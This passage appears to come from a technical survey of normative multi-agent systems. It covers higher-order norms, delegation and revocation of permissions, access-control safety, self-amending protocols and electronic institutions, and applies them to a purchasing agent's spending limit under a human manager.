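In Boella and van der Torre's logic, the part of O's rule that conflicts with M's has no effect. King, Li and colleagues (2015), in *A Framework for Institutions Governing Institutions*, instead let the lower rule stand and record that it breaks a higher one. Their norms take two forms:

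```
obl(aim, deadline)
pro(aim, deadline)
```

An agent fulfils the obligation `obl(a, d)` if *a* happens before *d*, and violates it if *d* comes first. An agent violates the prohibition `pro(a, d)` if *a* happens before *d* or at the same moment. The aim *a* and the deadline *d* can be events (such as leaving a street), facts (such as being in it) or other norms. A norm that contains another norm is called a higher-order norm, because it regulates which norms another authority may impose.

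The framework arranges institutions in tiers. Tier 0 consists of the agents and their actions, tier 1 imposes norms on the agents, tier 2 imposes norms on tier 1, and so on. Each tier can monitor everything below it but may impose norms only on the tier directly beneath.

In King and colleagues' example, a client wants photographs of weather damage from people who happen to be nearby. The client's contract is tier 1. If the client asks, the contract obliges the photographer to reveal their location before leaving the area, and to supply a photograph before leaving. Tier 2 is a policy that the photographer has written for any contract on offer. The photographer's authority over the client's contract comes simply from being free to refuse it. When the photographer enters a sensitive location L, the policy imposes this second-order prohibition, shown here without the parties' names:

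```
pro( obl(provide_location(L), leave(L)), leave(L) )
```

The inner norm obliges the photographer to reveal location L before leaving it, but the outer norm forbids the contract from imposing that obligation until the photographer has left.

King and colleagues ran the two tiers on a sequence of three events. The client asks for a photograph in street A, the photographer walks into street B, which is sensitive, and the client asks for the photographer's location. The program found two violations by the contract, which had imposed a duty to supply a photograph before the photographer accepted the request and a duty to reveal a location in a sensitive street. A second program then searched for the smallest repairs to the contract and proposed imposing the first duty only after acceptance and the second only where the location is not sensitive.

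Now suppose M lets O write P's rulebook but wants to stop O from permitting P more than 2,000 euros per order. M cannot write this directly as "O must not permit", because the framework has no term for permission. Whatever a rulebook does not prohibit, it permits. M must therefore require O's rulebook to contain a prohibition. Each time P opens an order *n*, M's tier imposes:

```
obl( pro(send_unapproved_over_2000(P, n), close(n)), send(P, n) )
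```

O's rulebook must forbid P from sending order *n* without approval if it exceeds 2,000 euros, and the prohibition must be in force before P sends the order. If O's rulebook sets the limit at 5,000 euros, the required prohibition never takes effect, and the program records a violation when P sends its next order, even one for 900 euros, because the fault is in O's rulebook.

Because the matching is literal, a stricter rulebook that forbids unapproved orders above 1,500 euros would also fail the test, unless O added the 2,000-euro prohibition to it. King (2016), in *Governing Governance*, reduces this problem with counts-as rules that connect a concrete rule to a more abstract one. The thesis also covers when a rule change takes effect, for example after a vote.

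O's 5,000-euro limit stays in force even after the violation is detected, and P breaks no rule of O's by spending 3,000 euros. King and colleagues intend this, because the designer of a lower tier may have good reasons to accept the consequences of non-compliance. Leaving a non-compliant rule in force is sensible for a contract that the photographer can reject, but risky for a rulebook already in use. Alpha could use the program to test O's rulebook before it goes live. The program can try every sequence of events up to a chosen length, and M can refuse to activate a rulebook that fails.

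### Passing on a power

M can give O permission to spend up to 5,000 euros or, separately, the power to give P that permission. Many access-control systems combine the two. In *Dynamics in Delegation and Revocation Schemes* (Aucher, Barker and colleagues), for instance, each grant names a grantor, a receiver, an action and an object, and states whether the receiver may perform the action and whether the receiver may pass the permission on. A grant can't allow the second without the first, so nobody can pass on a permission that they may not use themselves. This suits the owner of a file who shares it with colleagues, but not Alpha, where O should set P's limit without ever buying anything.

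In 2001, Babak Sadighi Firozabadi, Marek Sergot and Olav Bandmann proposed authority certificates, which separate a permission from the power to create it. An authority can issue a certificate that gives P permission to spend, or one that gives O the authority to create such permissions even if O has no permission to spend. *Constrained Delegation*, by Bandmann, Dam and Sadighi Firozabadi, adds limits on the shape of a delegation chain. For example, M could let O empower purchasing agents directly but not appoint other authorities to do so.

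Aucher and colleagues also borrow a distinction between two kinds of delegation from the work on certificates, which matters mainly when someone revokes a privilege. The first kind creates a new privilege that belongs to the receiver and may outlast the grantor's own. In the second, delegation by proxy, the receiver acts through the grantor and depends on the grantor's privilege.

### Does the raised limit survive?

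On Monday, M empowers O to change P's limit. O raises the limit to 5,000 euros on Tuesday, and M revokes O's power on Wednesday. On Thursday, P plans to place a 3,000-euro order without approval.

Under the rules for `raise` in the previous section, it may, because O had the power when it made the change on Tuesday. Losing that power on Wednesday prevents O from making further changes but does not undo the earlier one.

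Alpha could instead require an unbroken chain of authority behind P's permission whenever P uses it. Aucher and colleagues define such a chain as one that starts from a "source of authority" for the resource, here M, and in which every intermediate party is still entitled to pass the permission on. The chain for the 5,000-euro limit ran from M through O to P. M broke it on Wednesday, so P's limit returns to the 1,000 euros that M granted directly.

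Either rule is coherent, and the better one depends on why M acted. Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues, in *Resilient Delegation Revocation with Precedence for Predecessors is NP-Complete*, compare an employee who moves to another post with one who has abused their rights. It makes sense to keep the permissions the first employee gave to others and to delete those the second gave. P should probably keep its 5,000 euros if O has moved to Alpha's logistics team, but should not if B talked O into raising the limit.

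Åsa Hagström and colleagues provided the standard classification of revocations in 2001, drawing on schemes already in use in databases. It has three independent choices, which Cramer and colleagues summarise:

- **Propagation.** A local revocation affects only O. A global one also affects those who received permissions from O.
- **Dominance.** A weak revocation removes only M's own grant to O. A strong one also removes grants to O from other parties whose authority depends on M.
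- **Resilience.** M can delete the grant, after which somebody else may renew it. Or M can issue a negative authorisation, a standing ban that overrides new grants until M lifts it.

Together these give eight schemes. The effect of dominance is easy to miss when O has only one source of power, so suppose that M also has a deputy, N, and that N has separately empowered O. To fit Aucher and colleagues' model, assume for the moment that O also holds the permission it passes on. Their definitions then give the following results when M deletes its grant to O:

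| M's revocation | O's power afterwards | P's limit afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak, local | Survives through N | 5,000 |
| Weak, global | Survives through N | 5,000 |
| Strong, local | Gone | 5,000, with M as the new grantor |
| Strong, global | Gone | 1,000 |

Both weak revocations leave O as powerful as before, which M may not realise. Without N, a weak revocation would have the same effect as a strong one in this case.

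The strong, local revocation deletes O's grant to P and replaces it with one from M, because the model requires every permission to have an authorised grantor. An auditor who reads only the current grants will conclude that M gave P 5,000 euros, although M never considered the figure. Alpha therefore needs to keep the old grant in a separate history.

Global revocation is probably the safer default for an autonomy setting. If P's limit falls unexpectedly, P asks for approval more often than necessary, which M will soon notice. But a high limit that unexpectedly stays in place may go unnoticed until P has spent the money. Global revocation does not cancel orders P has already placed, because P had permission when it placed them.

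Aucher and colleagues also describe a finer scheme, in which the revoker's trust in each recipient affects which permissions remain in force. M could let P keep the higher limit but withdraw it from another purchasing agent to which O had also granted it. This is closer to how a careful manager would act, but it requires M to decide how much it trusts every agent downstream.

Cramer and colleagues showed that the definitions of standing bans by Hagström's group and by Aucher and colleagues both have a security flaw. In certain arrangements of several bans, an agent gets access even though every chain from the owner to that agent passes through a party that has banned it. A safe definition exists, but Cramer and colleagues proved that deciding who has access under it is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large case. If the hierarchy is a tree, in which each party has at most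 one superior, the time needed grows only with the square of the number of parties. The hierarchy with M above O and O above P is a tree, but it stops being one if N can also empower O.

### Could the power ever reach the wrong agent?

M can check each grant and still miss what several grants make possible together. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) gave this problem its standard form, the safety question: starting from the current distribution of rights, can any sequence of commands put a given right somewhere it was not before? The model was designed for users and files, but it also fits agents and limits.

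The model records rights in an access matrix, which has a row for each subject, or active party, and a column for each object. Subjects count as objects too, so one agent can have rights over another. A command first tests whether certain rights are present. If they are, it runs basic operations that add or delete a right, or create or destroy a subject or object.

Suppose M owns O and P, has the right `raise` over P, and Alpha's system offers two commands:

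```
command lend(X, Y, Z)
  if own in (X, Y) and raise in (X, Z)
  then enter raise into (Y, Z)

command hire(X, Y)
  create subject Y
  enter own into (X, Y)
```

With `lend(X, Y, Z)`, an owner X can share its power over Z's limit with Y, an agent X owns. M uses `lend(M, O, P)` to give O power over P's limit, as intended. But M also owns P, so `lend(M, P, P)` would work too and give P power over its own limit.

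M can be trusted not to do this. Harrison and colleagues recommend removing trusted parties from the matrix before the test, since otherwise nearly any system in which owners share rights would count as unsafe. With M removed, O still has `raise` over P but owns nobody to lend it to. But O can use `hire` to create a helper, H, and lend H the right. H can then raise P's limit, even though M does not know H exists. P still cannot get the right, because no remaining party owns P and `hire` gives ownership only of new agents.

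So the answer depends on whether M asks about any agent or about P in particular. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li distinguish six versions of the safety question by differences of this kind. They also correct two faulty arguments in the 1976 paper, neither of which affects its main theorem.

That theorem states that safety is undecidable in general, meaning that no program can answer the safety question correctly for every set of commands and every starting matrix. Tripunitara and Li proved that the question is also undecidable for one named party and one named object, which is the case an auditor of P would ask about.

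The 1976 proof uses access rights to simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that moves along an endless tape, reading and writing symbols according to a finite table of rules. Harrison and colleagues represent each cell of the tape by a subject, and each subject owns the next, which keeps the cells in order. A right that the subject has over itself represents the symbol in its cell, and another marks the machine's position and current state. For each entry in the machine's table, they write commands that delete the old symbol and state and enter the new ones. If the machine runs past the last cell, a command creates another subject.

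The right that stands for the machine's final state then appears in the matrix exactly when the machine reaches that state. A program that could decide safety for every protection system could therefore predict whether any given Turing machine will reach its final state. Mathematicians had already proved that no program can do this, so no program can decide safety for every protection system.

None of this makes Alpha's system undecidable. A few lines of reasoning settled the case of `lend` and `hire`. Harrison and colleagues make the same point and advise designers to look for restricted systems in which an algorithm works. The known results vary a good deal:

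| Restriction on the system | Can a program always decide safety? |
| --- | --- |
| None | No |
| Nobody can delete a right, subject or object | No |
| Nobody can create a subject or object | Yes, but probably in exponential time at worst |
| Each command performs one basic operation | Yes |
| The rules of one system by Jones, Lipton and Snyder | Yes, in time proportional to the system's size |

Harrison and Ruzzo published the result about deletion in a 1978 paper, which Purdue University's lecture slides *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model* summarise. Jones, Lipton and Snyder's system dates from 1976. *Foundational Results*, a chapter in the textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science*, contrasts it with the general case.

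Limiting each command to one operation would exclude `hire`, which both creates an agent and records its owner. Harrison and colleagues considered that restriction unrealistic. A ban on new agents is more practical. With three agents and two rights, the matrix has 18 yes-or-no entries and therefore 262,144 possible states, which a laptop can search easily. Ten agents give 200 entries and about 10⁶⁰ states, too many to check one by one, and for some sets of commands there may be no efficient alternative. The ban also rules out an orchestrator that continually creates helpers. Alpha could instead let O create helpers but exclude `raise` from the rights that anyone can lend to them, which removes the leak to H without a general algorithm.

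A matrix entry can stand for an ability or an institutional power. Alpha should test both, because O's helper might gain one without the other.

### Who empowers the top authority?

Every chain in these examples starts with M. M presumably got the power from a director, who got it from the board. If each authority needs a higher one to make its acts legitimate, the chain either never ends or ends with an authority whose own acts nothing makes legitimate.

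Von Wright examined this regress in *Norms of Higher Order*, a chapter of his 1963 book *Norm and Action*. He calls a norm valid if another norm permits its author to issue it, and invalid if another norm forbids its author to issue it. He thus treats normative power as a kind of permission. When M raises P's limit during the spending freeze, the new limit is in force but invalid in von Wright's sense, whereas Artikis and Sergot would call M's act valid. "Authorised" is a less confusing word for von Wright's "valid".

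Von Wright avoids the regress because he holds that an authorised norm needs a higher norm that permits it, but that the higher norm need not be authorised itself. People have issued only finitely many norms, so the search for higher norms always ends. It may end at a norm that a still higher norm forbids, in which case whoever issued the forbidden norm has usurped power. Otherwise it ends at a sovereign norm, which no higher norm permits or forbids and which is therefore neither authorised nor unauthorised. The other norms in a system belong to it because they can be traced back to the sovereign norms of a single authority.

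This solves the logical problem, but it gives nobody a reason to obey the sovereign. Legal philosophers have proposed other stopping points. Hans Kelsen ended the chain with a basic norm that lawyers must presuppose when they treat a legal order as binding. H. L. A. Hart ended it with a rule of recognition, which exists because officials use it to identify the law. Computer scientists usually stipulate where the chain ends. Aucher and colleagues name a source of authority for each object, and Harrison and colleagues start from a given matrix.

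A stipulation is enough to run the software, but Alpha has to exempt its top authority from some of its own rules. Suppose a rule forbids anyone to issue a norm without express permission. Von Wright points out that if this rule applied to everyone, it would also forbid the act of issuing it. It can consistently apply only to subordinate authorities.

The top of a hierarchy can also change without anyone following a procedure. In von Wright's account, a usurper's norms are in force if people follow them, and they become sovereign if the superior gives up and the prohibition against the usurper lapses. At Alpha, O might defy M and set P's limit for a year, during which M stops objecting and everyone comes to treat O's figures as final. Under von Wright's theory, O would then be a new source of authority. Hart's test would probably give the same result, at least within the purchasing department.

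In Alpha, however, the chain of authority above M continues into employment contracts, board decisions and company law. The top entry in the software should therefore name a person or office whose appointment the auditor can check in documents that no agent can edit. If the top entry names O, the auditor can still ask the board who put O there.

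## Changing the rules while the system runs

M can change P's limit, but so far nobody can change the rule that gives M this power without stopping the system and rewriting its specification. That becomes a nuisance if Alpha doubles its number of purchasing agents and M can't keep up with the forms. Letting every agent rewrite every rule would be worse, since the rules would then protect nobody. *A Formal Specification of Dynamic Protocols for Open Agent Systems* (Artikis, 2010) instead gives agents a limited power to amend the rules that bind them, and a procedure for using it.

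The paper extends two 2009 conference papers and starts from a protocol in which a chair assigns a shared resource to subjects who request it. The idea of amending such a protocol comes from research on formal debates, where debaters can pause to argue about the rules.

### Which rules the agents can amend

The designer first divides the rules into core rules, which always apply, and degrees of freedom, which come in several ready-made versions. The example has three degrees of freedom:

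| Degree of freedom | Versions |
| --- | --- |
| Who should get the resource next | First come, first served; random choice; priority for a particular kind of use; priority for subjects without sanctions |
| How many times in a row the chair may assign it to the same subject | 3, 6 or 9 |
| What the holder may do with it | Anything; only the use named in its request |

These combine into 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 complete sets of rules. An amendment replaces one set with another, and the agents can't write their own.

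The agents share resources at level 0. At level 1, they vote on changes to the rules of level 0, and at level 2 they vote on changes to the voting rule of level 1. A designer can add more levels, but the agents can never change the rules of the top one. In the tiers described by King and colleagues, a separate rulebook governs each rulebook below it, whereas here the same agents can take part at every level.

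### From proposal to vote

A transition protocol leads from one level to the next:

1. A subject proposes a new set of rules for level 0 or level 1. It has the power to do so if the set differs from the current one, no other vote on that level is under way, and the set has certain properties that the designer requires.
2. Another subject seconds the proposal. Without a second, nothing happens.
3. Any subject may object. If nobody does, the change takes effect at once, without a vote.
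4. If somebody objects, the proposer and the objector argue the matter.
5. The subjects vote, except those under sanction. The chair counts the votes, and the rules change when the chair validly declares the motion carried.

The required properties exclude three of the 24 sets, and no subject has the power to propose those three. They give priority to a particular kind of use but let the holder use the resource for anything, so a subject could gain priority by naming the favoured use and then use the resource for something else.

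Permission to propose is narrower than power. If *a* is the current set of rules and *b* the proposed one, a subject with the power to propose *b* has permission if and only if

*d*(*a*, *b*) ≤ *D* and [*U*(*b*) ≥ *U*ₘᵢₙ or *U*(*b*) > *U*(*a*)]

Here *d* is the distance between the two sets, *D* is the largest distance allowed, *U* is the expected utility of the whole system under a set of rules, and *U*ₘᵢₙ is its minimum. To calculate the distance, the designer gives each version a number and combines the differences, weighting some degrees of freedom more heavily than others. Utility could be how quickly the chair serves a request.

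The distance limit favours gradual change. If versions 3, 6 and 9 have the numbers 0, 1 and 2, and *D* is 1, nobody may propose going straight from 3 to 9. But the agents can go to 6 and propose 9 from there, so the limit slows the change without ruling it out. Badly chosen limits can also leave the agents with no permitted proposal from most sets of rules. Artikis suggests testing for this before launch with the Causal Calculator, a program that works out what follows from a specification in C+.

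### Two votes

In the published run, a chair and six subjects share a processor. The chair initially serves requests in order of arrival, and both voting levels require 75% of the votes. Subjects 1, 2, 3 and 5 ask for the processor, in that order. Subjects 3 and 5 want the chair to pick at random from the waiting requests, because they might then get the processor sooner. That change would need five of the six votes, so they first try to change the voting rule.

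| | First proposal | Second proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Content | Level 1 decides by simple majority | The chair picks at random |
| Proposer and seconder | Subjects 3 and 5 | Subjects 5 and 3 |
| Objector | Subject 1 | Subject 2 |
| Permitted? | Yes | No, because expected utility is too low |
| Majority required | 75% | More than half |
| Votes | 5 to 1 | 3 to 2 |
| Result | Carried | Carried |

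Subject 5 incurred a sanction for the second proposal and lost its right to vote, so only five subjects took part. But it had the power to make the proposal, so the vote went ahead and the new rule took effect. The chair then gave the processor to subject 3, which had been third in the queue.

The old voting rule would have blocked the change, since three votes out of five is 60%. Even if subject 5 had kept its vote, four out of six would have been only 67%, which was still not enough. The sanction therefore penalized the offender without protecting anyone else.

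The old voting rule had some protection, because changing it also took 75% of the vote. That would have been enough if every subject had voted both times with random selection in mind, because only four subjects wanted random selection and four votes could not have changed the voting rule. The fifth vote came from subject 2, which then objected to random selection and lost. Artikis gives no reason for subject 2's first vote, but a voter who likes simple majorities in general could easily make this mistake by not foreseeing the next proposal.

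Random selection also left the system's expected utility below the minimum. When this happens, another rule in the specification obliges any subject with permission to propose a different set of rules to do so. Subject 3 has already had its turn by then, but the proposals may eventually repair the damage.

### Agents that vote on their own limits

The procedure would also work for autonomy settings, which Artikis does not discuss. Suppose Alpha has six purchasing agents, including P, with O as the chair. One degree of freedom is the limit on orders placed without approval, which can be 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 euros. If the agents repeat the published run, P makes a forbidden proposal to raise everyone's limit to 5,000 euros and loses its right to vote, but the proposal still passes by 3 to 2.

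Alpha's position is worse than this. Subjects 1 and 2 opposed random selection because another subject's gain was their loss. A higher spending limit may suit all six purchasing agents, for instance if Alpha scores them by the number of orders they complete. Alpha bears the cost of bad purchases but has no vote. If all the agents favour the higher limit, P needs only one other agent to second its proposal. Nobody objects, so the limit becomes 5,000 euros without a vote, and the majority required makes no difference.

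### Protecting the limit

A rule is entrenched if it is harder to change than other rules, as a constitution usually is. Artikis entrenches the top level completely, but in the run this fixed only the majority needed to change the voting rule below. If the designer had fixed that voting rule too, random selection would have failed. A fixed voting rule would help Alpha less, because a proposal that suits every agent either avoids a vote or wins it. Alpha would do better to entrench the range of the limit by letting the agents choose only 500, 1,000 or 2,000 euros.

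The drawback of entrenchment is that bad rules stay in place too. If prices double and 2,000 euros no longer buys a laptop, somebody has to bypass the procedure and edit the specification, which leaves the auditor no proposal, objection or vote to examine.

Alpha could also make the utility test a condition of the power to propose, as the required properties already are. Subject 5's second proposal would then have had no effect, whoever seconded it. But the utility test is less reliable than the test for required properties. A designer can establish before launch that a set of rules is inconsistent, whereas expected utility is a forecast that changes with the number of agents, the resources available and how often agents break the rules. If a low forecast only makes a proposal forbidden, a majority can still overrule the forecast, though the proposer loses its vote. If the forecast determines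 who has the power to propose, nobody can overrule it, and whoever calculates it has a veto.

When a rule excludes interested parties from the vote, the result depends on who counts as interested. Suppose all subjects vote as they did in the run. If the rule excludes those who hope to gain from random selection, subjects 3 and 5 drop out, the vote is 2 to 2, and the proposal fails. If it excludes everybody with a request pending, subjects 1 and 2 drop out as well, and the proposal passes by 2 to 0. At Alpha, all six purchasing agents have an interest in their own limit, so nobody would be left to vote.

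The remaining option is to rely on people. The designer decides who has which role at each level, so Alpha could give votes on the limit only to M and M's deputy, or let only M second a proposal to raise it. The agents could still propose a higher limit, and could lower it without M. This prevents both the 3-to-2 vote and the change that nobody opposes, but it takes up M's time. Six agents can produce more proposals than one manager can read, and M may start approving them without thinking. Artikis mentions a cap on the number of changes an agent may propose, which would help. M's silence would also have to count as a refusal, whereas in the original procedure a seconded proposal passes if nobody objects.

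For a spending limit, the best of these arrangements is probably a fixed ceiling plus M's consent to any increase, since a delayed purchase usually costs less than a bad one. Voting among the agents makes more sense for matters such as queue order, where the voters bear the consequences.

### Institutions that adjust their own rules

Alpha could also have software amend the rules, with no part for the agents. *Norm Adaptation of Autonomic Electronic Institutions with Multiple Goals* (Bou, López-Sánchez and Rodríguez-Aguilar, 2006) starts from an electronic institution, a software environment that applies rules to the agents interacting in it. The paper makes the institution autonomic, or self-managing, by adding goals and a normative transition function, which takes the current norms, the goals and a set of measurements and returns new norms.

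The test used a simulated road junction with ten cars and no traffic lights. Two norms required cars to give way, one to cars on the right and the other to oncoming cars when turning left. A car that broke either norm lost points as a fine, and the institution replaced cars that ran out of points. Each car obeyed with probability 0.5, or 0.7 if the fine exceeded a threshold. To find fines that kept collisions and offences low, the institution used a genetic algorithm, which tries many settings in simulation and creates new ones from the best.

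The institution found fines above the threshold for all three populations of cars, but some were far above it. For cars with a threshold of 5 points, it chose fines of 14 and 11. A fine of 6 would have worked just as well, but nothing in the institution's goals favoured the lower fine.

Bou, López-Sánchez and Rodríguez-Aguilar, in *Self-adaptation in Autonomic Electronic Institutions through Case-Based Reasoning*, later added two goals, to expel few cars and to use few police agents. The learned fines were then closer to the threshold:

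| Threshold | Fines with two goals | Fines with four goals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 14 and 11 | 8 and 6 |
| 10 | 15 and 12 | 13 and 12 |
| 14 | 15 and 15 | 15 and 15 |

The comparison is rough, because the later cars also responded more strongly to high fines. But one would expect this effect from a goal of keeping expulsions low. If Alpha's software adjusted P's limit only to prevent bad purchases, nothing in its goals would keep the limit from falling too low, and P might well have to ask before buying even a box of pencils. Those goals would also have to include limiting the burden of asking.

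The later experiments also let the institution adapt while it ran. Its library of 756 cases recorded how different populations behaved under certain fines and policing, and which settings suited each population best. Every 2,000 time steps, the institution checked whether it was meeting its goals. If not, it looked up the most similar case and adopted the recommended settings. In 750 runs, about 90% met the target after five or six checks. Halfway through each run, the experimenters replaced the whole population, and the institution recovered to about the same level within six checks.

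The cars had no say in any of this, which Bou and colleagues present as the main difference from earlier systems, in which agents reorganise themselves. Excluding the agents would prevent P and a friendly colleague from raising their own limit. That authority would pass to whoever sets the goals and their weights. In the traffic experiment, the weights were 0.4 each for collisions and offences and 0.1 each for expulsions and policing. At Alpha, somebody could raise P's limit indirectly by giving more weight to speed, so the auditor would need a record of changes to the weights as well as to the limit.

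The cars also could not learn. An agent that understood how the institution worked could behave well for a few checks until the rules became looser, and so influence the rules without having a vote on them.

### Revising norms from records

Both kinds of system need an estimate of what a new rule would do. *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2022) derives revised norms from records of the agents' behaviour, treating the agents as black boxes. An earlier method by the same researchers revised the sanctions instead, but it required knowledge of the agents' preferences, which Beta would be unlikely to disclose about B.

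It revises prohibitions that have three parts: a condition, a forbidden state and a deadline. For example, a vehicle that enters the second kilometre of a motorway must not exceed 70 km/h until it reaches the seventh. P's limit has the same form. Once P opens an order for more than 1,000 euros, P must not send the order until M has approved it.

Somebody outside the method first labels each recorded journey good or bad. In the experiments, the label depended on travel time and carbon dioxide emissions. A perfect norm is one that every bad journey breaks and no good journey does, and a norm's accuracy is the share of journeys it sorts correctly. Deciding whether a perfect norm exists is NP-complete, so the program instead generates stricter, looser and otherwise altered versions of the current norm from situations in the records, then picks the most accurate.

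Dell'Anna and colleagues ran 100 simulations of 1,500 vehicles each, starting from randomly chosen speed limits. Altering the norm raised average accuracy from 54% to 78%. On separate traffic with no speed limit, accuracy rose only from 50% to 59%, so part of the improvement was specific to the traffic that the old norm had produced. This matters for any change to an agent's autonomy, because the agent will probably behave differently under a new limit than it did in the records.

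Like the autonomic institution, this method can shift authority without anyone noticing. If Alpha used it on P's limit, whoever labelled past orders good or bad would largely determine the new limit. It would be safer to treat the program's result as a proposal for M to accept or reject.

The records may also be one-sided. Dell'Anna and colleagues describe a speed limit so strict that every vehicle crawls and causes a jam. Every journey then complies with the norm but is bad, so the program can only suggest a stricter limit, when the road needs a looser one. Similarly, if P has always obeyed its limit, Alpha has no records of unapproved orders above 1,000 euros. Alpha knows how often M approved P's larger requests unchanged, which is some evidence of P's judgement, but P made those requests knowing M would check them. Dell'Anna and colleagues recommend collecting data under different norms,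 or under none. For Alpha, that would mean letting P spend 3,000 euros without approval for a trial period, which M would have to authorise before there was any direct evidence that P could handle the higher limit.

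## Electronic institutions: roles, scenes and mediated messages

When M submits a form to raise P's limit, software has to receive the form, check M's role and change the limit. An electronic institution, an idea that comes from a fish market, does this for a whole group of agents. It defines their roles, the messages each role may send and the consequences of each message, and every message between agents passes through it.

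### The fish market

Noriega's *Regulating Virtual Interactions* describes how fishermen in the Catalan port of Blanes sell their catch through an auction house, which labels each box of fish with its weight, variety and quality. The auctioneer starts at a fairly high price and rapidly calls lower ones until a buyer says "mine". The buyer then owes the auction house that price, and the auction house takes a commission and pays the fisherman.

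A counts-as rule turns the word "mine" into a purchase, but only when a buyer admitted by the auction house says it during the auction, while a box is on offer. Several other rules make sure that the purchase goes through. For example, the house checks beforehand that the buyer has enough credit.

Noriega's 1997 doctoral thesis used this market as the model for auctions among software agents. Its protocol covers every outcome of a price call. A single bidder with enough credit gets the box. If the credit falls short, the bidder pays a fine and the auctioneer starts again at a higher price. The auctioneer also restarts at a higher price if several bids arrive at once. If nobody bids, the auctioneer calls a lower price, or withdraws the box if the next price would fall below the seller's minimum.

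Software buyers also caused a new problem. Two agents with the same strategy may bid at the same instant every time, so the auction never ends unless the rules include a way to break the tie.

### Scenes, and the network that links them

Noriega's general model starts with a shared language, which fixes the vocabulary, the roles and the form of every message. A bid might look like this:

```
inform(b7, buyer, a1, auctioneer, bid(box12, 9), 10:04)
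```

At 10:04, agent b7, acting as a buyer, informs agent a1, the auctioneer, that it bids 9 euros for box 12. The institution controls the agents that play internal roles, such as the auctioneer, while buyers and sellers come from outside.

Agents can interact within the institution only by sending messages. A message can stand for a physical act, provided that somebody makes sure the act follows. *Communicating Open Systems*, by d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues, gives the example of correspondence chess, in which a player moves a piece by posting a letter that names the move.

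A scene is a meeting with a fixed protocol, such as an auction. Formally, it is a state machine with one initial state, at least one final state, and arrows between states. Each arrow is labelled with a message pattern or a time-out, and the scene moves along it when an agent sends a matching message or the time runs out. A message that matches no arrow from the current state is inadmissible. The designer also sets how many agents may play each role and in which states they may enter or leave. Buyers, for example, may have to wait outside until the auctioneer is ready.

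Scenes form a network, connected by transitions that check whether an agent may proceed. A buyer, for example, goes from admission to the auction room and then to the settlement of accounts. An agent can change roles during a transition. Several copies of a scene can run at once, as when the auction house sells fish in two rooms.

Norms connect what agents say in one scene with what they must say in another. Their general form is "if agents have sent these messages and these conditions hold, then some agent must send that message". For example, a buyer who makes the winning bid in the auction room must pay in the settlement scene.

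A designer draws all this in ISLANDER, a graphical editor that checks whether every role can get from a scene's entrance to its exit, and whether an agent with an obligation can reach the scene where it must fulfil it. ISLANDER then produces a file for AMELI, the software that runs the institution. In *AMELI*, Esteva, Rosell and colleagues (2004) present it as a general-purpose system that can run any institution specified this way, so a firm does not have to program new software for each market.

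### A bid on its way through the governor

AMELI gives each outside agent a governor, a program that belongs to the institution and passes on the agent's messages. Fornara, Lopes Cardoso and colleagues describe the governor's job in detail in *Modeling Agent Institutions*. Suppose the auctioneer has just called 9 euros for box 12, and b7 wants it.

1. Agent b7 sends its bid to its governor. It has no other connection to the institution and no direct line to other agents.
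2. The governor keeps the institution's rules and an up-to-date copy of its state. It checks that b7 is a buyer in this scene, that the scene is in a state that admits bids, and that the bid meets any further conditions.
3. If a check fails, the governor rejects the bid and nothing changes. If all of them succeed, it forwards the bid to the scene manager, another program of the institution, which moves the scene to its next state.
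4. The governors of the other participants tell their agents whatever the rules entitle them to know.

The governor never inspects b7's internal workings, so the same bid would face the same checks whether it came from a scripted agent, a learned agent or a person using a suitable interface.

In this standard design, a message that breaks the rules has no effect, so an agent has the power to do something exactly when it has permission. A change like M's during the spending freeze, which was forbidden but valid, could not happen.

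### Rules for permissions that change

To separate power from permission again, the institution needs a record of what each agent has tried to say as well as what it has said. García-Camino, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues, in *A Distributed Architecture for Norm-Aware Agent Societies*, provide one. When an agent sends a message, the institution records an attempt, and rules determine what becomes of it. Each rule has conditions on the left, and on the right the facts to add or remove. With the notation simplified, the most important one reads:

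```
attempt(m), permitted(m), not prohibited(m)
    →  remove attempt(m), add accepted(m)
```

Under this rule, a message needs an express permission, so weak permission is not enough. The rule also lets the institution conveniently revoke one agent's permission. If all buyers have permission to bid, a prohibition that names only b7 overrides that permission for b7 without affecting the other buyers.

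Designers can enforce a norm by blocking forbidden messages or by punishing the agents that send them. García-Camino, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues (2006), in *Norm-Oriented Programming of Electronic Institutions*, use a language that allows both, and they write the fish market's credit requirement each way. One rule prohibits a buyer from bidding if its credit is below the latest price. The other accepts the bid, deducts a tenth of the price from the buyer's credit and obliges the auctioneer to restart the bidding 20% higher.

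Permissions can also have a time limit. García-Camino (2010), in *Normative Regulation of Open Multi-agent Systems*, translates "permitted between these two times" into two rules, one that adds the permission at the start and one that removes it at the end.

### A scene for adjusting P's limit

The following scene for adjusting an agent's autonomy is built entirely from parts published in these works. None of the works is about adjusting autonomy, and the scene itself is not a published system.

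The scene has three roles. P plays the purchaser, O plays the orchestrator, and M or M's deputy plays the manager. ISLANDER lets a designer declare two roles incompatible, so that no agent can play both in the same run of the institution. Alpha would declare the purchaser role incompatible with the other two. B has no role in this scene, and its governor would reject any message B tried to send in it.

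Each copy of the scene deals with one request:

| Current state | Message | Who may send it | Next state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open | Request an amount until a given time | Purchaser | Pending |
| Pending | Grant an amount until a given time | Manager, or orchestrator up to 1,000 euros | Raised |
| Pending | Refuse | Manager, or orchestrator if the request is for up to 1,000 euros | Closed |
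| Pending | None for 24 hours | Nobody (time-out) | Closed |
| Raised | Revoke | Manager, or orchestrator if it made the grant | Closed |
| Raised | None when the grant expires | Nobody (time-out) | Closed |

O's right to grant small amounts would matter if, for example, M had cut P's ordinary limit to 500 euros after a bad purchase and P needed 800 euros for an afternoon. Under the 24-hour time-out, an unanswered request counts as refused.

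In García-Camino's style, again simplified, the central rules are:

```
plays(A, orchestrator)
    →  add prohibited(grant(A, P, x, t)) where x > 1,000

state(pending), attempt(grant(A, P, x, t)),
permitted(grant(A, P, x, t)), not prohibited(grant(A, P, x, t))
    →  remove state(pending), remove attempt(grant(A, P, x, t)),
       add state(raised), add accepted(grant(A, P, x, t)),
       add permitted(order(P, y)) where y ≤ x

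state(raised), accepted(grant(A, P, x, t)), now ≥ t
    →  remove state(raised), add state(closed),
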